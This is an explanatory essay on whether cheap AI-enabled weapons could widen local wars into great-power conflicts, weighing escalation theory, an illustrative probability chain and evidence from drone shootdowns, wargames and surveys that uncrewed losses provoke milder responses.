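# How Local Wars Could Grow into Great-Power Wars as AI Weapons Spread Across Borders

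## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Armies and armed groups now use artificial intelligence in many of their weapons and supporting tools. AI software helps drones find and follow targets, turns intelligence into target lists, breaks into computers and fabricates recordings of people and events. Much of this software is cheap and spreads easily across borders. One claim about catastrophic risk is that these tools could turn a dispute that would usually stay local into a war among several states or even between great powers. A great power is a state able to fight a major war far from home, which today means mainly the United States, China and Russia.

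The claim has two conditions. A dispute between local parties, such as two neighbours or a government and a rebel group, would have to grow into a regional war, in which several states of one region fight, or into a war between great powers. AI tools would also have to make that growth materially more likely. This second condition is harder to show because local disputes drew in outsiders long before AI existed, as in July 1914. A big war in which both sides used AI-guided drones would therefore prove very little. Better evidence would be a particular step that the governments would probably not have taken, or not so fast, without the tool.

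The claim is about how wars spread rather than how often they start. In *Wargame of Drones*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) pointed out that researchers had mostly asked whether drones tempt leaders to use force, and had paid far less attention to what happens once a crisis is under way. Drones could make clashes more common but less likely to spread. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a region has twenty armed clashes in a decade and one in twenty spreads, which gives one wide war. If cheap drones double the clashes to forty but only one in fifty now spreads, the expected number of wide wars falls to 0.8. If the share stays at one in twenty, the number doubles to two. Estimating the number of wide wars therefore requires studying both how clashes begin and how leaders behave during them.

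### Escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller, Medeiros and colleagues, 2008), a study from the American research organisation RAND, adds that the increase must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. A threshold is usually a line that both sides recognise and whose crossing invites a stronger response. The first death of a foreign soldier is one example. More shelling of the same trenches may not count as escalation under this definition, however many people it kills.

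People who study escalation distinguish vertical escalation, which means fighting with heavier weapons or against more sensitive targets, from horizontal escalation, which means fighting in more places or among more states. The claim about AI tools mainly concerns horizontal escalation, though vertical escalation often comes first and gives outsiders a reason to join.

Suppose two invented countries, Norvia and Sudria, share a river border. Sudria has a defence treaty with one great power, and Norvia gets weapons and advisers from another. For years the border guards have shot at each other across the water, and nobody abroad has cared. One spring Norvia sends an armed drone over the river and destroys an empty Sudrian police post. Sudria fires rockets at the airfield the drone came from, which is vertical escalation. Norvia moves its drones to a third country, Estria, and Sudria bombs them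 there, which is horizontal escalation. The bombs also kill two advisers from the great power that arms Norvia.

Each of these moves can mean different things to the two sides. Lin-Greenberg treats escalation as action and reaction, in which each side responds to the threshold it believes the other has crossed. Norvia's leaders may have thought the drone was a mild gesture, since nobody was aboard and nobody died. If Sudria's leaders saw it as the first armed attack on their soil in a generation, the rockets were a response to a more serious act than Norvia thought it had committed.

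The best-known picture of this process is the ladder in Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965), with 44 rungs by which the United States and the Soviet Union might pass from a quarrel to all-out nuclear war. Norvia's drone raid would sit at about rung 8, "harassing acts of violence", which Kahn describes governments as carrying out partly through unattributed channels. Border fighting with thousands of soldiers belongs on rung 12. The raid on Estria looks like rung 13, where one side retaliates outside the main theatre. Kahn thought this especially escalatory if the second theatre was sensitive.

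Kahn thought a conflict could start up the ladder without reaching the top. He called the ladder a methodological device and wrote of the many paths up it, "none of which are necessarily or inexorably to be followed". He thought governments are held back more by fear that the other side will overreact than by the drawbacks of the escalation itself. Prospect magazine reported that strategists have gone back to his ladder to work out how the war in Ukraine might turn nuclear. The ladder is rather coarse for describing local wars. More than half of its rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons, and the first is used at rung 15, so the fourteen rungs below must cover everything from a shot across a river to a conventional war between great powers.

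Morgan and colleagues have a more basic complaint, which is that "you cannot fall up a ladder". They prefer the image of a party crossing a steep mountainside, where the worst outcome lies at the bottom and a slip takes you towards it. On their account a conflict can escalate in three ways:

- Deliberately, when a government crosses a line knowing that it is one, to gain an advantage, to avoid defeat or to send a signal.
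- Inadvertently, when it does something on purpose without realising that the other side will see a line crossed.
- Accidentally, when somebody bombs the wrong building or strays over a border.

Their example of an inadvertent step shows how much the choice of weapon can matter. In 1995, late in NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target simply because the missiles suited the job. No one had used them in that conflict before, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders took it for a major escalation. RAND's *Understanding Escalation* (2025) adds that in a war or an intense crisis, the side that sees its threshold crossed will more likely than not presume the other meant to cross it. A drone that crossed a threshold because it had lost its way would therefore probably be seen as a deliberate escalation.

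Escalation may also have no single decisive moment. RAND's example is General Douglas MacArthur's drive towards the Chinese border in late 1950, whose cumulative effect brought China into the Korean War. Some Cold War theorists built models in which nobody ever decides on war. Instead, a government takes a step that gives up some control, and the risk of war then rises by itself. *Explaining Limited Conflicts* observes that these models did not specify exactly how events might get out of control. One can read the claim about AI tools as a possible explanation.

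### Thresholds, and why some lines hold

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why enemies observe limits during a war. They bargain over how to fight as well as over who wins, and they do so mostly through actions because they can hardly negotiate terms directly. A limit set this way has to be simple enough for both sides to find it independently. Schelling wrote that restrained wars need "conspicuous stopping places". A national border is one because it is on everybody's map, and a border that follows a river is even more distinctive. His example was the Yalu River, between North Korea and Manchuria, which the United States did not bomb across in the Korean War. All-or-nothing rules hold better than rules of degree for the same reason. "No gas" is a clearer limit than "some gas", which leaves open how much, where and against whom.

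Richard Smoke (1977), in *War: Controlling Escalation*, called such a line a saliency. He defined escalation as an action that "crosses a saliency which defines the current limits of a war", taken by someone who cannot know how the other side's reactions will combine with his own to push both across further lines. Norvia and Sudria began with three saliencies: the river, the absence of any third country and the absence of dead foreigners. Norvia chose to cross the river, but neither government chose to lose all three limits.

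Schelling gave two reasons why a crossed line draws a response. The first is that the crossing may change the military situation, so that the other side has to do more or lose. He thought this was mainly why China entered the Korean War. The second is that letting a broken rule pass would encourage more breaches, even if this one left the military balance much as it was. He put the American reply in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964 in this category. A single cheap drone over a border seldom changes who is winning. If it provokes a response, it will usually be for the second reason, and the response will depend on what the responding government thinks the breach meant. A few hundred drones in one night can do enough damage for the first reason to apply too.

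There are two complications for the newer tools. Henry Farrell and Charles Glaser (2018) argued that if governments come to see cyber attacks as different in kind from physical ones, answering one with the other may look like escalation even when the damage is equal. A government that fires a missile in response to a hacked power station could believe its response is proportionate while its opponent sees a new war. The second complication is the number of governments involved. Schelling had two superpowers in mind, as the later critique *Contra Schelling* stresses. The invented dispute already involves five governments, and Estria or a great power may not understand a line that is clear to both Norvia and Sudria.

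### What the tools are

AI warfare tools are weapons and software that use machine learning to find targets, steer, plan strikes, break into computers or fabricate media. The four main kinds are drones with machine guidance, software that proposes targets or plans to commanders, AI systems that largely run cyber operations, and tools that fabricate recordings, images and text.

Many drones fall outside the definition. A pilot with a video link can fly one into a truck without any machine learning, and a long-range drone that follows satellite navigation to fixed coordinates needs neither a pilot nor AI. Such drones are still cheap, put no crew at risk and cross borders, so much of what people say about AI weapons is true of any cheap drone. Machine guidance may allow a drone to keep working after jamming has cut the radio link, allow it to pick out a target that has moved, or allow one person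 to manage many aircraft.

The tools also differ in how much control they leave to a person. Remote control leaves the most, because a person steers the weapon and decides when it strikes. With more automation, a person picks the target and the machine flies the last stretch alone. In still more automated systems, software proposes the target and a person approves it, or the machine goes ahead unless a person stops it. An autonomous weapon, which leaves the least control, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has launched it.

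Drones fall at many points on this scale. Planning software is around the middle as long as an officer approves each strike, though an officer who approves a target every few seconds adds little judgment. A cyber operation can be close to the autonomous end, because an AI agent inside a network can choose its own next step. A machine usually makes fabricated media and a person releases it, although automated accounts can do both.

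By Schelling's reasoning, autonomy would make a poor threshold because it comes in degrees and the other side can't easily see it. A radar operator watching a drone cross a border can't tell whether a pilot or a program is steering it. So governments probably won't react to AI as such the way they would to poison gas. If AI affects how far wars spread, it is more likely to do so by changing how many attacks there are, how fast they come and how hard they are to trace.

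### Three ways to cross a border

"Spreading across borders" can mean three different things, and arguments about the subject often slide from one to another.

AI weapons can cross borders in three ways. First, a government or company may sell or give a finished weapon to someone abroad. Others can then identify, press or blame the supplier, whose own soldiers may come along to train the recipients. Second, the components may travel separately. Traders ship motors, cameras and chips that also go into toys and farm equipment, and anyone can download a trained model that its developer has published. In that case, there may be no supplier whom a worried great power could ask to stop. Third, the tool itself may fly into another state or reach into it through a network. RAND's 2025 study singles out cyber tools here because they can disrupt a society from inside an opponent's territory in ways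 that earlier theories of escalation did not consider.

All three occur in the invented dispute. Norvia's patron gave it the drones, Norvian engineers added target-recognition software they had found online, and one of the drones flew over the river. Only the flight crossed a threshold between the two neighbours. Lin-Greenberg put the number of countries operating aerial drones at more than 80 in 2022. That figure measures ownership, which affects who is able to fight. It does not measure how often those drones enter a neighbour's airspace or how the neighbour responds, which affects who gets drawn in.

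### Where the disagreement lies

Some writers argue that cheap AI tools widen wars, because they let more parties strike further, faster and with less risk of discovery. Others argue that using machines makes escalation less likely, because a government that has lost a drone has less reason to hit back hard than one that has lost a crew. Still others argue that alliances and interests determine how far a war spreads, whatever weapons the parties use.

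These views are partly compatible. Morgan and colleagues wrote that "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons", which sounds like the third view, but then added that more speed, range and lethality let a force cross thresholds faster. Much of the disagreement is about the size of each effect, and it depends on four questions of fact.

The claim raises four questions. The first is how far the tools have spread, and whether that includes AI or only drones. If small states and armed groups mostly have remotely piloted aircraft, the case against AI in particular is weak so far. The second is whether border crossings draw in outsiders or only lead governments to protest and move on. The view that machines absorb shocks depends largely on the answer. The third is whether the victim can establish who carried out an attack and who ordered it, which specialists call attribution.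 If it cannot, it may hold back because it has no culprit, or it may strike the wrong one, and a proxy (an armed group or state that fights with an outside power's support) makes both mistakes more likely. The fourth is whether leaders keep enough time to stop. Norvia and Sudria had days between the incident at the police post and the advisers' deaths, enough for a telephone call, but the most alarming versions of the claim concern a crisis in which they would have had only minutes.

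## The case that cheap AI weapons turn local wars into larger ones

Few people who hold this view think a drone could start a world war by itself. They argue that cheap AI weapons make each of several steps a little more likely:

1. Force becomes cheaper, in money and in soldiers' lives.
2. More states and armed groups acquire the weapons.
3. They attack more often, and further from the front.
4. Some attacks hit outside states, or leave an outside state's partner close to defeat.
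5. Those outside states intervene.
6. Rival great powers join opposite sides, and their forces meet.

Different people have argued for different parts of this chain. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) give the most complete recent version in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. They ask whether wars among smaller states and armed groups deserve nearly as much attention as a direct clash between great powers, and they think the usual answer, that such wars matter far less, is poorly supported.

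### Cheaper wars

The early steps of this argument come mainly from *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024). Leaders hesitate to attack partly because their own soldiers will die and the public will blame them for it. Even without superhuman AI, machines can take the place of many of those soldiers, so a government attacking a much weaker country faces less anger at home. Machines also make it easier for near equals to start "low intensity" conflicts, which can then broaden.

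The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons will obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than soldiers do. Even so, extra wars could kill more people than the machines save. If machines cut the deaths in an average war by 40% (an invented figure), total deaths still rise once the number of wars grows by more than two thirds.

An air force can also send aircraft on riskier missions if they are cheap enough to lose. The Valkyrie is an uncrewed American jet that can escort crewed fighters, and its maker has put the price at $2–5 million. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect some budget combat drones to cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much as the crewed aircraft they could replace.

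This step holds only if fear of casualties restrains leaders, or if the money saved is enough to matter on its own. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a 2023 doctoral dissertation that RAND published in 2026, provides some evidence against the first condition. It combines a game-theoretic model of major powers confronting each other over a third country with a study of Russian opinion. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost or raising the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is certain. In the opinion study, however, robots made no significant difference to Russian support for a military intervention, and moral arguments had the largest effect.

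That is one scenario in Russia, and opinion elsewhere may differ. Still, it suggests that money and the odds of winning may deter war more than grief at home does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) nevertheless repeats the older argument that human losses are the political barrier to war and autonomous weapons are a way around it.

### More owners

The political scientist Sarah Kreps explained in Brookings' *Cascading chaos* why AI tools are harder to contain than nuclear weapons. A nuclear programme needs a lot of money, scarce materials and rare expertise, while AI tools need far less capital and companies sell many of them to anyone. Armed groups can adapt these products or get systems that a state has developed and exported. A ban on the weapons might even backfire, because it would bind only governments and so increase the armed groups' relative advantage.

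Simmons-Edler and colleagues think restrictions on chips would fail too. Their example is the V-Bat, a drone that can fly in autonomous swarms. Its on-board computer performs 100 trillion operations a second, while the American export controls of the time started at 4,800 trillion, 48 times as many. Most of the software is open to everyone, and engineers who can adapt it work in ordinary companies worldwide.

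*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) describes a slower spread as likely. Armies resist new methods, early systems fail in embarrassing ways, and training the most advanced models takes computing power and expertise that few governments have. States and activists have also held back some weapons before, including blinding lasers.

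I think much of this disagreement is about which tools people have in mind.

A small image-recognition program that runs on a cheap chip can spread almost anywhere. Software that helps a general staff plan a campaign will probably spread more slowly, but this weakens the case only a little, because the escalation from local to larger wars depends mostly on the small program. It also depends on buyers who can use the weapons well, and learning to do that takes longer than buying them. Kempkey and colleagues make all their judgements conditional on this spread, and accept that the effects will come later or be weaker if it falls short of expectations.

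### More attacks, in more places

A writer in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, describes drones as a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they don't bear the consequences. A commander who would never send a pilot over a defended border may send a drone. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that nobody knows how well AI weapons will perform until they are used in combat. Governments may therefore overestimate them, spend heavily to keep up with rivals and even seek out conflicts in which to test them.

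There is better evidence that wars serve as tests for AI weapons than that anyone seeks a war for that purpose. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is transforming conflict and peace* lists Ukraine, Gaza and the 2026 Iran war as test beds for military AI, but that doesn't show that anyone started these wars to use it.

Competition can push governments towards weapons they don't fully trust. A government whose enemy jams its drones' radio links has a good reason to automate them. If its leaders expect to lose without automation, they may accept a serious risk of accidents. The enemy's leaders can reason the same way, and two hostile countries then have poorly tested weapons even though each made a sensible choice.

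The fighting may also move away from the front. When an army sends machines instead of soldiers, its enemy can no longer hurt it much by killing troops. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect weaker countries to turn instead to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians. As an example of how far cheap weapons already reach, the Brookings essay cites the 2019 drone attack on heavily guarded Saudi oil installations, which it attributes to Iran and which Yemen's Houthi movement claimed.

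This argument holds only if the new attacks add to those that would have happened anyway. If a government sends drones instead of bombers, the technology may leave the region calmer.

### How outsiders get involved

An outside state can enter a local war because someone hits it by mistake. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI weapon patrolling a border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire or recommends doing so. They also describe brittleness, the tendency of AI systems to fail in conditions unlike those of their training. A weapon that works in European countryside may do badly in the tropics, so exporting weapons to places where nobody has tested them could make mistakes more common. Kempkey and colleagues add that an autonomous weapon in a proxy war could fire on a great power's own forces.

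An outside state can also enter a war because its partner is losing. Paul Huth, a political scientist cited by Kempkey and colleagues, studied 58 cases in which great powers had committed to defending an ally. In 41.4% of them, the commitment failed to stop the adversary from escalating. An outside state in that position has to do more or let its partner down.

AI may make it seem less risky for a patron to give more help. The patron can share machine-analysed intelligence or supply drones while putting fewer of its own people in danger, and can deny involvement more easily. Kempkey and colleagues think this also makes it easier for one patron to replace another. In the Sahel, where three military governments expelled French forces and turned to Russian paramilitaries, a new patron could use cheap drones in place of some of the troops and equipment it would once have needed. But this help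 can widen the war only if it is large or visible enough that a rival feels obliged to respond.

### When great powers meet

Kempkey and colleagues name three places where rival powers are already involved. Chinese pressure on Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef, could bring in the United States through its defence treaty with the Philippines. India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power backers. At least six outside states provide material support in Sudan's civil war, and a Russian naval base there would put Russian ships near American ones in the Red Sea. AI did not create these rivalries, but it could widen the conflicts if an autonomous weapon hit the wrong ship or a fabricated recording convinced one side that the other had attacked.

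Writers in 2023 and 2024 worried a good deal about leaders who are tempted into war because they risk little by fighting. More recent writers give more space to leaders who misread events or cannot stop them. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) warns that software advising commanders can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, which makes it easier for adversaries to misjudge each other, though it also lists a lower threshold for going to war as a risk. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the most extreme outcome. In its scenario, governments show toughness by programming stricter responses into their drones, one border violation sets off another, and the resulting war kills almost everyone. The paper gives no probability for this scenario, which requires several governments to let machines decide whether to retaliate and never take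 that power back.

Maas and colleagues would count such a war as a global catastrophe if it killed at least one million people, across several regions of the world, within at most several years. They doubt that autonomous weapons could do this on their own in the near term, because militaries would need enormous numbers of them and already own more destructive weapons. Part of their evidence is a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. That forecast predates the mass use of drones in Ukraine, so production is a weaker limit than the forecast suggested.

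They see much more danger where AI meets nuclear weapons, and they describe six ways it could raise the risk:

- Governments could let AI take part in launch decisions, though few seem interested.
- Faster fighting could leave leaders less time to think.
- AI could fail in systems that nuclear forces depend on, such as power grids.
- Fabricated information could mislead the people deciding.
- AI-assisted hackers could attack nuclear command systems.
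- Better tracking of submarines and other nuclear forces could make a first strike look attractive, or make the other side fear one.

A local war could plausibly trigger the problems with time, information and hacking, but the others depend more on what the nuclear powers do in peacetime. This matters because most of the catastrophic harm would come from the last step in the chain. A regional war can be terrible and still fall far short of the threshold that Maas and colleagues use.

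### The chain as a calculation

Kempkey and colleagues write the direct route from a local war to a great-power war as a product:

*rate of local conflicts × rate of great-power involvement × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of de-escalation)*

They call the result a probability, but because it starts from a rate of conflicts, it is easier to read as the expected number of great-power wars in a given period. Each later term is conditional, so it assumes the earlier steps have already happened.

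The table divides the chain into slightly smaller steps, and all its numbers are invented. The first row combines the effects of cheaper force, more owners and more frequent attacks.

| | Without AI weapons | Every step up by a fifth | The same, but intervention half as likely as at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local conflicts in a decade | 40 | 48 | 48 |
| Chance that one hits an outside state or leaves its partner near defeat | 20% | 24% | 24% |
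| Chance that the outside state then intervenes | 25% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Chance that rival great powers then join opposite sides | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Chance that their leaders then fail to prevent a war | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Expected great-power wars in a decade | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Without AI weapons, this imaginary world has a great-power war about once every 500 years. Raising each of the five steps by a fifth makes that about once every 200 years, because 1.2 to the fifth power is about 2.5. Someone studying only one row might reasonably call the effect modest.

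The last column shows that if governments are half as likely to intervene, perhaps because the attacks kill fewer people, that one change cancels the other four. To tell whether AI raises the overall risk, one therefore has to know roughly how much it changes the risk at every step, not just that it raises the risk at most of them.

The rows can also affect one another. Suppose cheap drones add eight conflicts a decade, but these are mostly small raids on empty buildings. The average conflict is then less likely to hurt an outsider, so the second row should fall as the first rises. Raising only the first row would overstate the danger. Kempkey and colleagues warn against the related mistake of counting the spread of AI several times because it appears in several parts of the argument. They put no numbers into their formula. They are more confident that the risk rises than about how much it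 rises, and say the increase through proxy wars may be small.

### Can so many steps all go wrong?

One objection is that escalation through this many steps will nearly always stop partway. The Cold War seems to support this, since it had dozens of proxy conflicts but no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

Kempkey and colleagues reply that this record could mean either that the pressure to escalate was low or that leaders were good at containing it, and they believe it was the latter. The superpowers had ways to talk to each other, hours to decide, proxies they could keep at some distance and a shared understanding of each other's nuclear red lines. AI could weaken several of these at once. Faster weapons leave less time, fabricated media make messages harder to trust, and shared targeting data tie a patron more closely to its proxy.

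This is a good reply, but some of the evidence for it is irrelevant. The paper cites 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984. Those show that nuclear forces were dangerous to operate, not that proxy wars were pulling the superpowers into a fight. The paper also concedes that one step can weaken the next. A patron that hides its role gives its rival less reason to respond, and Russia's use of proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022 kept that conflict from becoming a direct clash with NATO. If AI makes secret help easier, it could increase outside involvement while reducing escalation.

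Their other reply is that a local war can raise the risk of great-power war without itself spreading. A second formula multiplies the normal risk of great-power war by an "instability effect", where 1.0 means that local wars make no difference. Distrust over proxies could push it above 1.0, and so could an arms race that starts when one side's new weapon does well in somebody else's war. This argument avoids the long chain, but it is harder to test, since the eventual war might break out years later and somewhere else. The effect might also fall below 1.0, because weapons that favour the defender should make war less attractive. In Ukraine, for example, cheap drones have inflicted very heavy losses on massed armoured attacks.

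### Is this only an argument about drones?

The other objection is that AI contributes little to the risk, since most of the steps from a local war to a larger one could happen with any cheap drone. The Brookings essay concedes that drones were already spreading and "did not need AI", and that AI increases the threat but did not create it.

One reply is to accept the point. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that the danger they describe exists whether the weapons are autonomous or under strict human control, as long as they replace people on the battlefield and are critical to how wars are fought. On this account, AI still matters because it would let a few people send out thousands of drones without a trained operator for each one.

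In 2025 Simmons-Edler and colleagues tried to distinguish AI-powered weapons from autonomous ones more sharply. They defined an AI-powered weapon as one that cannot work without machine learning, carries risks specific to it, and uses it to choose targets or apply force. The Israeli Harpy, a 1980s drone that homes in on radar signals, is autonomous but falls outside the definition because its simple tracking makes it predictable. A weapon trained to recognise vehicles may pick out the wrong ones in a new country, and its operators may not be able to explain why. AI therefore plays a distinct role in the step where an attack accidentally hits an outsider.

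In practice, AI weapons are hard to separate from other drones. The paper's list of AI-enabled systems includes the Geran-2, a Russian long-range drone whose basic version flies to fixed coordinates. If specialists working from a definition include it, much of the evidence about "AI weapons" is probably about drones in general.

The two replies also lead to different policies. If the problem is unpredictable software, governments can test it better or keep it away from borders. If the problem is that attackers lose no soldiers, better software won't help and could make things worse. Simmons-Edler and colleagues took the second view in 2024 and recommended that armies not send autonomous weapons into combat without a significant number of their own soldiers alongside. The recommendation is consistent with that view, but it asks governments to keep their soldiers in danger so that leaders will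 think harder before going to war.

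## The case that uncrewed weapons make escalation less likely

Sending soldiers into combat alongside the machines, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend, might make leaders slower to start a fight. But it also exposes those soldiers to attack, and their deaths give a government a strong reason to hit back. Lin-Greenberg argues that uncrewed weapons allow "remote-controlled restraint": a government that loses a machine will respond more mildly than one that loses a crew, so the crisis is less likely to grow.

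The thesis applies only to how a state decides to respond after another state shoots down its aircraft. If Sudria had shot down Norvia's drone over the river, Lin-Greenberg would expect Norvia to protest or say nothing. If the same missile had killed a Norvian pilot, he would expect Norvia to think seriously about bombing the missile battery.

### Why a lost machine provokes less

Part of the explanation is that governments retaliate to prevent the next attack, either by destroying the weapons used in the last one or by showing that they will punish attacks. They usually try to do about as much harm as they suffered, because doing more invites another round. Losing a machine is a small harm, so a small response is enough. Voters are also less likely to demand a big one, although officials may still worry about looking weak.

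The emotional mechanism is anger about an attack that has already happened. Killing people makes their compatriots angry enough to want to punish the killer even when punishment is risky or would hurt them too, but few people get that angry about the loss of a machine.

The two mechanisms can have opposite effects. Losing an old helicopter may matter little to an army, but the deaths of the two conscripts aboard could enrage the country. Losing an advanced spy drone may be a serious military setback, though no one would grieve. Remote-controlled restraint should be strongest when the drone is cheap.

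A government can also deny that a lost drone was its own, which is much harder when the other side has a prisoner or a body. In his doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) found that the United States generally refused to acknowledge the drones it lost during the Cold War, even after its rivals had paraded the wreckage through their capitals. By contrast, when North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 Americans, the United States began a large military mobilisation.

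The best-known crewed aircraft lost in the period was the U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in 1960. The Soviets captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg says the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone, which is plausible but can't be tested.

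### The Dakastan wargames

In a wargame, people make decisions in an invented crisis. Most wargames give every player the same crisis, so they can't show how much any one detail matters. In autumn 2017, Lin-Greenberg ran seven games that differed only in the type of aircraft the players lost.

He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander. In the scenario, an American ally called Dakastan has a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia, whose proxies have been attacking it. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12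 Liberty, a crewed plane, and that all four people aboard had died.

None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed military strikes. One moved its flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another threatened sanctions and gave future drones a fighter escort. The other two relied on shows of military strength, and one of them also made a diplomatic protest. All three teams that lost a crew included strikes in their plans, and two of them would also have sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

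The discussions contain some evidence for both mechanisms. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." But players in every game talked mostly about preventing the next attack. The drone teams also worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected. They wanted to respond and looked for a way to do it without killing anyone.

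The contrast between the teams is slightly less clear than four against three. According to the dissertation, one drone team first agreed to destroy the missile site and only later settled for a show of force. One of the teams that lost a crew planned no punitive strike and would have attacked only forces that interfered with the recovery.

This matters because there were so few games. If the aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were always going to propose strikes, the chance that those three would be the ones that lost a crew is 1 in 35, so luck is an unlikely explanation. If only punitive strikes count, two teams proposed them, and the chance that both had lost a crew rises to 1 in 7. Lin-Greenberg acknowledged in *Game of Drones* (2019) that the sample was too small for statistical analysis and that a real test would need hundreds of games.

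The games' results also can't separate the effect of American deaths from the effect of having a crew aboard, because every team with a crewed aircraft lost four Americans.

### What happens if the pilot survives

Surveys can separate the two. For his dissertation, Lin-Greenberg asked 78 American officers how the United States should respond after a rival shot down a spy plane in international airspace. Some read that the plane was a Global Hawk drone, and others that it was a crewed U-2 whose pilot had been killed, captured or rescued. They could choose to do nothing, lodge a diplomatic protest, impose economic sanctions, make a show of force, or launch a limited airstrike on the missile site. He put the same question to 1,609 members of the American public.

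| What the United States lost | Officers: airstrike | Officers: airstrike or show of force | Public: airstrike | Public: airstrike or show of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 21% | 37% | 8% | 20% |
| Crewed plane, pilot rescued | 32% | 53% | 16% | 36% |
| Crewed plane, pilot captured | 26% | 68% | 21% | 50% |
| Crewed plane, pilot killed | 57% | 81% | 27% | 47% |

Each group of officers had only about 20 people, so the gap between 21% and 26% amounts to one officer. The public groups had about 400 people each, so their results are more reliable. Members of the public were twice as likely to want an airstrike after a downed pilot was rescued as after a drone was lost, although nobody died in either case. Lin-Greenberg's later survey of 158 officers also found milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, whatever happened to the pilot. He suggests that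 firing at a crewed plane shows a willingness to kill, and that the pilot's survival looks like luck.

Israel's behaviour in February 2018 fits this argument. According to Alnajar's review of Lin-Greenberg's later book, Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences after losing an F-16, even though the pilot survived.

The table also shows how far restraint goes. About a fifth of the officers would have bombed another country over a drone.

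### Turkey in 2015 and Iran in 2019

The closest thing to a natural experiment is a pair of shootdowns near the Turkish-Syrian border in autumn 2015. On 16 October, Turkish jets shot down a drone that had flown about three kilometres into Turkey and ignored three warnings. Russia took no visible action. On 24 November, a Turkish F-16 shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber near the same border. Both crew members ejected, and Syrian rebels shot the pilot dead as he parachuted down.

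This time Putin spoke of "a stab in the back by the accomplices of terrorists" (DW, *Moscow reacts with fury*, 2015). Russian aircraft bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria. Russia also sent long-range S-400 air-defence missiles to its Syrian base and armed its bombers to fight other aircraft, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Security Update* (2015). By 1 December the Russian government had approved economic sanctions, while Turkey refused to apologise (Casagrande and Brignola, 2015).

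This comparison is better than most because the place, the two governments and the season were the same, but it has a gap because Russia never admitted that the drone was Russian. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey shoots down drone near Syria, US suspects Russian origin* quoted the Russian defence ministry as saying that all its drones were operating "as planned", and the American official who suspected the drone was Russian called the information preliminary. The case shows how useful denial can be if the drone was Russian, but otherwise Russia had nothing to retaliate for.

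A drone's owner can deny that it is theirs, even to an ally. In October 2023 an American F-16 shot down an armed Turkish drone that had come within half a kilometre of American troops in Syria. The Pentagon called this a "regrettable incident", according to DW's *US shoots down Turkish drone over Syria* (2023). According to Reuters' *US jet shoots down Turkish drone in Syria, officials say*, a Turkish defence official said that the drone did not belong to the armed forces, but did not say whose it was. As NATO allies, the two countries had other reasons to let the matter drop, so the absence of a pilot doesn't fully explain why they did.

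In June 2019, Iran shot down a $130 million drone that clearly belonged to the American navy. President Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone", and that a crew would have made a big difference. The American military prepared strikes on three Iranian sites. Trump said he stopped them ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him that about 150 people would die, which he thought was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. Fortune (2019) quotes him imagining "150 dead people" within half an hour of his order. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

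Trump's statement clearly supports the argument that uncrewed weapons encourage restraint. But the loss of one drone also brought the United States close to bombing Iran. Accounts differ on how close. MPR News' *Trump says he called off strike on Iran* (2019) reports that the strike had been ordered, while DW reported Trump's later remark that he had not given final approval and that no planes were in the air. He decided against the strike because of the number of Iranians it would have killed. He might well have approved a strike on an unoccupied target, such as an empty radar station.

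According to WOAI (2019), Iran said it had chosen not to shoot down an American P-8 patrol plane flying near the drone with 35 people aboard. Sparing the P-8 probably prevented a much worse crisis. It also suggests that Iran may have fired at the drone because it had no crew. If so, the absence of a crew made the first shot more likely as well as making the response milder.

### How far the evidence reaches

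All the players in the games were working for the United States, which has many drones and can lose some without much harm. A small air force might take the loss of its only long-range drone more seriously. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses once they start to hamper operations, and thinks states with small fleets would reach that point sooner.

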